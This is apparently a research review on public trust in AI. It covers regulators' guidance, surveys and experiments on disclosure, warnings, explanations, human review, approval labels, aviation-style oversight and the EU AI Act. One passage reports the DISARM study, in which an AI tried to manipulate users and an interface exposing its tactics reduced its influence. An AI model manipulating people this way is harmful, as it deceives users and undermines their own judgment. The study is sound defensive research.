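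Ofgem accepts that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", so it wants companies to plan for failures and have people and equipment in place to limit the damage. It recommends human oversight from the earliest stage, but warns that the people in charge may trust the AI too much or too little. The new edition also advises companies to record the basis for AI decisions and give users a way to challenge decisions that seem wrong.

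The public had some say in this guidance. Ofgem lists the customer workshops among the steps it took to develop the guidance, along with a call for input in April 2024 and a formal consultation that December. The charity Citizens Advice raised fairness and customers' access to redress in its *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input response*.

Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, also took part. It complained that the draft guidance was too prescriptive, partly because organisations would be expected to appoint an AI officer. Under the current guidance, they are only asked to consider the benefits of appointing one.

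Nuclear regulators have concentrated on the people who build and run the systems. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in the nuclear industry. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes this as the first such collaboration between international regulators. CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) say their paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. Their call for "the right balance of trust", quoted by NucNet, refers to trust between human operators and AI systems, not public trust.

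The joint paper seems to have had no public consultation. But the American regulator, the NRC, had held public workshops on AI in 2021, and it has answered comments from the public. In one exchange it published, a commenter who had been nervous watching automation at another kind of plant asked whether AI might automatically withdraw a reactor's control rods, which hold back the nuclear reaction. The NRC replied that the workshops had given it some idea of where the industry wanted to use AI, and that it was preparing for possible future uses.

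## Do explanations, warnings and human oversight increase trust?

Most people say they would trust AI more if it came with safeguards, such as monitoring or a human who can overrule it. In experiments, safeguards often change how much people trust or rely on AI, but they seldom make people better at telling good AI advice from bad. Detailed warnings lower trust in AI, and people who admit to using AI become less trusted themselves. People rely on AI more when they are given explanations or a little control over it. A human reviewer may reassure the public but still miss many of the system's mistakes.

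### What people say would help

Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system with each of eight safeguards in place, and on average 83% agreed. The share was highest, at 86%, for a right to keep one's data out of the system, and lowest, at 74%, for assurance by an independent third party. The other six all scored between 82% and 84%, although they were as different as monitoring the system's accuracy, training employees and letting humans override its output. KPMG, which sponsored the survey, sells third-party assurance, so the low score for that safeguard suggests that the sponsorship didn't distort the answers much.

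These answers are weak evidence that the safeguards would increase trust. Each statement combined "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" with an "if" clause naming something desirable. The 83% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed, and nobody had to say how much more willing they would be. Someone who went from completely unwilling to mostly unwilling could truthfully agree and still not trust the system. Six quite different safeguards also got nearly identical scores, which suggests that many people were just approving of safeguards in general.

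In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share who agreed rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while willingness to rely on AI fell. The answers seem to measure how much reassurance people want rather than how much a safeguard would reassure them.

Experiments are a better guide to what each safeguard does, including whether it makes people trust a bad system less.

### Admitting to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the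 designer disclosed it.

People who disclosed using AI at work were trusted less, even when they said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had checked its output. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. A positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly.

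Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy after all. For a purely selfish person, that depends on the chance of getting caught. If admitting to AI use lowered trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 30, a designer who stayed silent would lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. This may help explain why over half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey avoided revealing that they used AI at work.

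The lower trust can be justified. A student who assumed that her professor had read her essay may be right to trust the grade less when she learns that AI graded it. But AI proofreading is a poor reason to doubt a piece of work, and a drop in trust doesn't show that the work was any worse. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI label didn't change how much readers trusted a text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified. In the medical experiments, by contrast, an AI label also lowered people's opinion of the advice.

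Disclosure may reduce trust less when people already suspect that AI was used. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports an experiment with research paper abstracts, in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about the text's origin. Disclosure resolved suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy, though readers trusted abstracts written entirely by AI the least. If more people come to assume that AI helped write what they read, disclosing its use may reduce trust less.

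A short notice might even improve calibration. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. People checked sources more often with either disclosure, which is sensible when a text may contain mistakes, but trust and subscriptions fell measurably only with the detailed one. With only 40 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a small drop in trust from the one-line version.

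The penalty for disclosure may also vary between countries and industries. The experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) all used American, Dutch or British samples, and in advertising the effect of disclosure was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Warnings about AI's mistakes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT already carry a small notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings would work better for people looking for health information. Of the 500 American adults in the experiment, 116 saw only a standard notice at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards covered either the risks of AI in general or risks to health, and some people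 also read about why chatbots go wrong. Everyone then saw the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, but explaining why chatbots go wrong had no clear further effect. The cards also shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards search engines for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no clear difference for companionship, where people preferred a chatbot either way.

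The cards didn't make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the standard notice. More confidence wouldn't necessarily have been better, because it can be misplaced. In the British credit experiment, people who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but worse at spotting its errors.

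Encouragingly, the cards lowered trust more among people with little knowledge of AI. Among those who saw only the standard notice, people who understood AI least trusted it most, so the cards appear to have corrected some overtrust. But the experiment didn't test whether anyone became better at accepting good health advice and rejecting bad. It also measured trust soon after people had read about the risks, and the effect might fade.

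Warnings may be more useful when they concern what a particular system is doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people interacted with a manipulative AI, some of them using an interface that exposed its tactics. Those who used the interface changed their beliefs less than the others did and had much less trust in the AI's intentions. A random person from this group would give a lower trust rating than a random person from the other group about 72% of the time. Their distrust was justified because the AI was trying to manipulate them. An interface that gave the same warnings about honest systems might lower trust just as much, but it would only cause undertrust.

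Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers can backfire by creating overconfidence, but the study's data don't support this. Fifty-two people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages of financial, medical or AI-generated information. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar doesn't report how it differed between passages with and without disclaimers, and the claim depends on that comparison. The study also didn't test whether people trusted the passages more than was warranted.

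Todkar asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, and its position made no statistically clear difference. The answers are hard to interpret because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, nearly as high as the 3.26 for a banner. The claim about overconfidence is based on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Some people may well react that way, but a few comments can't show that disclaimers raise trust on average.

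### Explaining the AI's advice

An explanation could in principle work better than a warning, because it gives people something to check in each case. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as the workers. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the answer.

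On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation left them at 88%. Explanations made people slightly more likely to be right when the AI was right, but also more likely to accept its answer when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

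The book reviews were an exception. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these themselves, and explaining its answer improved their accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers also tried giving reasons for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less readily, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve their results, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

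A newer study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found much the same. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain evidently came from people accepting more of the correct advice, so it isn't evidence that they became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

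Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations even when the explanations have no basis in how the algorithm works, according to research cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021).

Some kinds of explanation work better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People are also more likely to question an AI if its visual and written explanations conflict. Perhaps explanations help people judge how much to trust an AI when they reveal a flaw people can recognise, like the false debts in the credit experiment, and otherwise mostly make the advice more persuasive.

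### A little control

Letting people adjust an algorithm's answers has a much larger effect on whether they use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast how high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned them more money. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

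In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 people, showed that how much they could adjust the forecasts hardly mattered.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
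| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average, which makes little difference when a forecast is typically off by 17.5. But they were more accurate on average than people who couldn't adjust the model, and earned more, because people who rejected the model often made very large errors of their own. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model also had a higher opinion of it, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again after learning how well they had done.

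*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared how control and explanation affected whether 280 people chose to use a model to forecast bicycle rentals. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 51% chose it, compared with 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model used the weather and the time of day made little difference, as 64% chose the model when they saw the charts and 60% when they didn't.

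Some people's adjustments may have been useful. Of the 68 people who made better forecasts than the bicycle model, 67 had access to its predictions. But small changes to a good forecast will sometimes improve it by luck.

Relying more on the models was wise in these experiments because the models generally made better forecasts than the participants. But a little control would probably make people rely more on a worse adviser too. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use a non-expert earlier participant's forecasts when they could modify them. A company with a poor algorithm could therefore win customers by adding a control that has almost no effect. An override on a heating system gives people more control than this, since a customer who gets cold can undo the system's decision.

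### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Most people affected by a government algorithm can't adjust it, so governments often require an official to review its decisions. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for this kind of oversight. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, while others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms under any of these policies.

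Officials may trust an algorithm too much or too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training doesn't solve the problem of excessive trust, since people still defer to automated systems after explicit instructions to check them.

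It is hard for a human reviewer to improve on an accurate algorithm. If an algorithm gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer who catches 40% of its mistakes, about the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, corrects 4 of them. If she also wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions, she adds 4.5 mistakes and leaves the results slightly worse. The job gets harder as the algorithm improves. If it gets 99 decisions right, she corrects an average of only 0.4 mistakes per 100 decisions, so she makes the results worse if she wrongly overrules more than about one correct decision in 250.

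Green also objects that requiring human review gives people a false sense of security about algorithms that may not be fit for use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's assessment of a defendant's risk when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all. Human review can also shift the blame for mistakes from the agency that chose the algorithm to a junior official with little power over it.

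There are good replies to part of this argument. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it, though the trial didn't compare them with AI alone. And a judge who overrules a risk score may be weighing something the score leaves out, so departing from an algorithm's advice isn't always an error.

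These cases show that human review can work, but not that it works wherever a law requires it. Green's proposal accounts for this by requiring an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that its human reviewers improve the results. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this evidence and approved.

Human involvement seems to raise public trust, though Green didn't measure trust. In the American experiment on choosing between medical visits, people were more likely to pick a visit if a clinician was there. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 84% said they would trust an AI system more if humans could correct or override it. Neither group knew how many mistakes the human would catch. An agency that wanted people's trust to match its reviewers' performance could publish how many of the algorithm's errors the reviewers corrected and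 how many of its correct decisions they overturned.

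## Does regulation make people trust AI more?

People who think AI is well regulated trust it much more than people who don't. But most people don't know of any law that applies to AI, so the laws themselves probably explain little of the difference. In most experiments, trust rises modestly when people hear that a regulator or auditor has approved a system, and it rises more if they trust whoever approved it. There is much less evidence on whether a regulator's everyday work, such as investigating crashes, affects public trust.

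### A model of what predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues used their 47-country survey to build a statistical model of who trusts AI. It has four predictors, each based on answers to several questions.

| Predictor | What it covers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate; confidence in organisations to use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
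| Expected benefits | How far people expect AI to do good | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it and training | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | Concern about the harm AI could do | −0.08 |

Each coefficient shows how much trust differs between people who differ on one predictor but match on the other three. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose a woman's view of institutions is one standard deviation better than average, which is better than about 84% of people's, and she is average on the other three predictors. The model predicts that her trust in AI will be 0.62 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 73% of people's. If her view of institutions were average but she were one standard deviation more worried about risks than average, she would still trust AI more than about 47% of people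 do.

The model also links trust to acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of 0.43. Institutions predict acceptance both through trust and directly, for a total of about 0.44 (0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17). The total for expected benefits is about 0.32, so benefits come much closer to institutions in predicting whether people accept AI than in predicting whether they trust it.

The 0.62 combines people's opinions of regulation with their confidence in hospitals, universities, governments and technology companies, so it does not measure what regulation does. The survey's separate correlations suggest that opinions of regulation matter more than confidence in organisations. Trust correlated at 0.67 with the perceived adequacy of regulation and at 0.54 with confidence in organisations, and those two correlated at 0.51 with each other. If they were the only predictors of trust, these correlations would imply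 coefficients of about 0.53 for perceived adequacy of regulation and 0.27 for confidence in organisations.

### Does the model show that regulation builds trust?

The questions about safeguards overlap with trust itself. People rated four statements: that AI is adequately regulated, that current law helps make its use safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with it. Someone who distrusts AI can hardly agree with the last statement, whatever she thinks of the law. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is so high for a survey of attitudes that some of the questions probably measure much the same thing.

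Trust could also shape opinions of regulation. Someone who trusts AI may assume the rules are adequate because nothing seems to be going wrong. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an American study, treats trust as a predictor of whether people support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. General optimism could also raise both trust in AI and ratings of regulation. Gillespie and colleagues call their predictors "drivers" of trust, but they caution in an appendix to their report against inferring causes from the data.

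Most respondents can't have been judging actual laws, because 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Yet 43% considered the safeguards adequate, so at least 26% of all respondents did so without knowing of any. They may have assumed that rules existed, or that ordinary laws on medicine and banking were enough.

Trends over time don't support a simple link either. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, average opinion of the safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7 while willingness to rely on AI fell. In South Korea, opinion of the safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 and willingness to rely on AI didn't change. In Japan, opinion of the safeguards rose slightly while willingness to rely on AI fell sharply. Across the 17 countries, changes in the two averages correlate at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

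### What people think of the law and what the law is

If people were responding to the law, those in countries with strict rules on AI should be more satisfied with the safeguards. The table compares the survey's results with the rules in place when the survey ended in January 2025.

| Country | Rules specifically for AI | Considered safeguards adequate |
|---|---|---|
| India | No general AI law | 73% |
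| Nigeria | No general AI law | 70% |
| China | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI | 69% |
| Latvia | EU AI Act passed, but no duties yet in effect | 52% |
| Singapore | Mostly voluntary guidance | 52% |
| United States | No general federal law, but some state laws | 29% |
| Finland | EU AI Act passed, but no duties yet in effect | 23% |
| New Zealand | No general AI law | 23% |

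Neither satisfaction nor awareness closely followed the strength of AI law. People in India and China were about equally satisfied, although only China had binding national rules written for AI. Latvians were more than twice as likely as Finns to be satisfied, although the same European Act covers both countries. Awareness of the law was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the EU had recently passed one of the world's most detailed AI laws.

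Satisfaction with regulation partly depends on how much of it people want, so people who want little can be satisfied in a country that has almost none. India was the only country where fewer than half of people (48%) thought AI needed regulating, and one of four where a majority thought there was already too much regulation. Finland had the highest share who thought AI needed regulating, at 86%.

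Laws could still affect trust indirectly. If a rule prevents a scandal by stopping a hospital from using a bad program, patients may trust the hospital more than they otherwise would have, even if they never hear about the rule. A survey that asks people about the law can't detect this effect.

### Telling patients that AI is approved

People often say that laws would make them trust AI more. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents considered national laws among the most important measures for increasing trust. Experiments that randomly assign who is told that an AI system has been approved are a better test of whether regulation increases trust.

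*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports an American experiment in which 3,000 people chose between imaginary visits about a rash. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which differed in three kinds of approval, the AI's accuracy, its training data and whether a clinician was present.

| Approval | Increase in the chance of choosing a visit |
|---|---|
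| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group | 11.1 points |
| Local hospital | 7.8 points |

An 11.1-point increase means people chose about 55.5% of the visits with an FDA-approved AI and 44.5% of the others. Approval had a similar effect on people's stated trust in the diagnosis. Approval by the local hospital had the smallest effect, although a local check is most likely to reveal that a program does badly on that hospital's patients or its old scanner.

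People valued FDA approval even though they had been told how the AI's accuracy compared with a doctor's. They may have taken approval as a sign that the accuracy claim was true, or that someone had checked for other dangers. Still, telling them that the AI was better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner, had nearly three times the effect of approval.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. They recruited 340 American patients through a website for research volunteers, who may be more trusting than most patients. When patients rated labels one at a time, a statement that the app had regulatory approval multiplied the odds of a higher rating for intention to use it by 1.73. For example, if 40% of patients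 would otherwise have said they were likely to use the app, about 54% would say so after reading about the approval. The statement also reduced doubts about the app.

The details of how a company protected patients mattered less than approval. The labels differed on whether the company would look for faults before they caused trouble or respond to them afterwards, and whether it would share patients' data only if they opted in or unless they opted out. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, however, a right to opt out of data use was the most popular safeguard. If patients respond more to the word "approved" than to what a company has to do, a weak approval process could win almost as much trust as a strict one.

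### Certification labels

A certification label shows customers that a system has passed an audit, much like an organic label on food. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested an existing Swiss label that has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Companies volunteer for the audit, outside auditors carry it out, and the label lasts three years.

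In the main study, 302 Swiss adults each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing disease. They rated both, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
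| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The design probably exaggerates the effect. No control group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and before the second rating the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Someone who had just said yes might feel obliged to give a higher rating.

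de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem in their first experiment by showing the label to only some participants. The label raised both trust and the intention to use AI, though the 128 people in that experiment were mostly young and came from social media. A later experiment found that labels had more effect when they listed the principles behind them.

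*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of approval generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), where many people liked the idea of a central authority issuing AI labels but some were sceptical of regulation in general. A label can let people rely on their trust in the issuer rather than in the system, but it can't help much with customers who have never heard of the issuer or dislike it.

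Labels may also do less for systems that people already trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews the mixed evidence and describes a proposed tipping point, a level of trust above which a label adds nothing. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, the label raised trust more for high-stakes uses, where trust started lower, but this may be because people care more about audits when they have more to lose.

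De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled AI system less after seeing a labelled one. That would be fair if the unlabelled system had failed an audit, but not if its maker was too small to pay for one. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label with 100 people, grading smart fridges and voice assistants from low to high. People trusted products with higher grades more and were willing to pay more for them. They judged unlabelled products much like those with a middle grade, so they would have overrated a bad product and underrated a good one. A graded label can correct both mistakes, but with a label that products either have or lack, people can't tell a product that failed from one that nobody has tested.

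### When a certified system makes mistakes

In most label experiments, participants never use the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises one in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those who believed it was certified gave it a higher average trust rating than the others did (3.53 versus 3.19) and planned to be slightly less vigilant.

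Once people had used the AI, its reliability affected their trust far more than the certificate did. A certified AI that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one, and the disappointment lowered their trust. However, certification led people to accept more of an unreliable system's correct advice, which they might otherwise have rejected along with the wrong advice.

People in that experiment could find out that the AI was unreliable. A patient whose scan goes through a certified program usually can't, so the initial boost in trust may last for years whether or not the program deserves it. She depends on others to notice the program's mistakes after approval.

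### What aviation regulators do after approval

Aviation has the best-known system for catching such mistakes. In the United States it works in five steps:

1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it.
2. Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents, and crews can report smaller mistakes in confidence.
3. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes. It can't punish anyone, but it can criticise the FAA.
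4. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA has to respond to those addressed to it.
5. The FAA can ground a type of aircraft until its maker fixes a fault.

Each step makes up for a weakness in the others. The entry test can miss a fault that only appears after thousands of flights, but incident reports may reveal it before anyone dies. Independent investigators can blame a faulty approval on the regulator that gave it. Publication lets other airlines learn from the mistake and lets outsiders see whether the regulator acted. The power to ground aircraft gives companies a reason to cooperate, and it means a plane still in service has done more than pass one test years ago.

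The confidential reports exist because of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over in 1976 because it had no power to punish pilots. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

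A similar scheme for medical AI could let a radiologist report that a program had missed an obvious tumour, even if she had nearly missed it herself. Her hospital might fix the problem, but every other hospital using the program could also learn of it from her report.

Publishing the number of mistakes each hospital reports can mislead people, though. Suppose one hospital's program makes 50 mistakes and staff report 40 of them, while another's makes 100 and staff report 10. The first hospital looks four times as dangerous, although its program made half as many mistakes. A regulator that ranked hospitals this way would penalize them for reporting mistakes honestly, so it should use reports to find faults and measure safety another way, such as by auditing a random sample of scans.

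There is no good evidence of how much these steps contribute to public trust in flying. Few passengers have read an accident report, and people may trust airlines simply because crashes are rare. The steps could still earn trust by making crashes rarer, but public opinion of Waymo suggests that a good safety record can take a long time to change people's minds.

### Crash reports and permits for driverless cars

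The rules for driverless cars include some of the same steps. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, as well as sufficiently serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. It publishes much of the data. In 2025 it relaxed some of the reporting thresholds and deadlines.

The largest gap is mileage, which companies can still withhold. A company might do so to hide a bad safety record or because its lawyers are cautious, and a ride-hailing customer can't tell which. Requiring companies to publish their mileage would cost them little, since they already collect the figures.

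California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles first permits a company to test cars with a safety driver, then to test them without one, and finally to offer them to the public. A separate state commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

Staged permits suit a product whose safety nobody can fully establish in advance. The company gathers evidence while a mistake can hurt only a few people, and the regulator can demand that evidence before allowing the next stage. In principle, this gives the public a simple reason for confidence, because a driverless car has already been through at least one stage with a driver.

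Few people may know about the permit stages. Los Angeles has these permits, but few residents rate driverless taxis as safe. The permits may still help, since even fewer residents might rate the taxis as safe without them. Nobody seems to have tested whether explaining the permits would help. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that people in Texas support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

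### Can approval create trust that a system doesn't deserve?

The experiments partly support this worry. Certification made people less vigilant before they had seen the system work, and information about how strictly a company checked for faults had less influence than approval itself. Some people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The Swiss label's criteria cover matters such as encryption and keeping the service running, so a diagnostic program could meet them and still miss many tumours.

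Approval should add more trust when more bad systems fail the test. Suppose companies submit 100 systems, 70 good and 30 bad, and the regulator approves 90% of the good ones.

| Share of bad programs approved | Good programs approved | Bad programs approved | Share of approved programs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 | 6 | 91% |
| 50% | 63 | 15 | 81% |
| 90% | 63 | 27 | 70% |

If an approved program is no more likely to be good than one picked at random, any trust that approval adds is undeserved. A regulator can't know exactly how many bad programs it has approved, but it can publish how many programs it rejected, how many approved ones were later recalled, and what it didn't test.

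Without a regulator, patients would usually have to rely on a company's advertising or the hospital's reputation rather than on careful judgement, and either could mislead them at least as badly as approval could. The risk of unearned trust is therefore a good argument for strict tests and graded labels but a weak one against approval.

### Regulators that are too close to the industry

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. This seldom requires bribery, because regulators need technical knowledge that mostly exists inside the companies, and agency staff may hope to work there later.

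The Boeing 737 Max shows how closeness to a company can damage a regulator's reputation, even in aviation. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. One plane crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the 737 Max before the FAA did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly there again, instead of relying on the FAA's.

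AI regulators may find it harder to stay independent of the companies they regulate, because the systems change quickly and few experts work outside the industry. But a regulator that refused to talk to companies would not understand what it was approving. Aviation partly addresses this problem by having one agency approve planes and another investigate crashes. Publishing the evidence behind each approval also helps, since outside experts can then challenge it.

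Wischnewski and colleagues' results suggest that a regulator's approval may mean little to people who think the regulator has been captured. But FDA approval raised the appeal of medical AI as much as the Mayo Clinic's approval did, even though Americans have little trust in their government to regulate AI. Perhaps people think of elected politicians when a pollster asks about "the government", but of scientists when they read "FDA".

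### The cost of waiting

Rules can also do harm by delaying useful systems. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI support helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If those results held in a country that screens a million women a year, a one-year delay would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening. Doctors would find some of them later, and others might never have caused harm, but for some women the delay could be fatal. These women would not know that a rule had hurt them, whereas many people would hear about a patient harmed by an AI that the regulator had approved too soon. A regulator that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to approve systems too slowly.

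Most people don't seem to think AI is overregulated. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 20% of people in advanced economies and 38% in emerging ones agreed that there was too much regulation of AI. But the question left out the harm that regulatory delays might cause, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis might answer differently.

Staged approval reduces the harm from waiting because some people can benefit while the evidence is still coming in. In the trial, half of the women had AI-supported screening before anyone knew the final results. The harm also depends on what the AI is used for. Delaying a program that finds cancer by a year can lead to deaths, while employers would mostly just lose some time if the program ranked job applicants.

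### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The European Union has one of the world's broadest AI laws, but many of its main requirements do not yet apply. Bans on some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Requirements for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. According to The Next Web, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

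The rules for "high-risk" systems matter more for trust in banking, energy and public services, since they cover uses such as credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Surveys taken before the rules apply can measure how Europeans feel about the promise of them, but not how they work in practice.

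Once the duties begin, companies will have to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and report serious incidents. For most high-risk uses outside those products, the Act lets the company check its own compliance before it puts the EU's CE mark on the system. Interviewees in Scharowski and colleagues' study wanted an independent body to award any label, but many customers who see the CE mark may not realise that the company awarded it to itself.

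## How do failures destroy trust, and can it be repaired?

A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, even when a human makes bigger ones, and they may come to expect other algorithms to fail too. Concealing a failure can damage trust in a company more than the failure itself. In experiments, apologies and promises win back some trust, but there seems to be no evidence that any AI service has regained the public's trust after a serious failure.

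### Why trust falls faster than it rises

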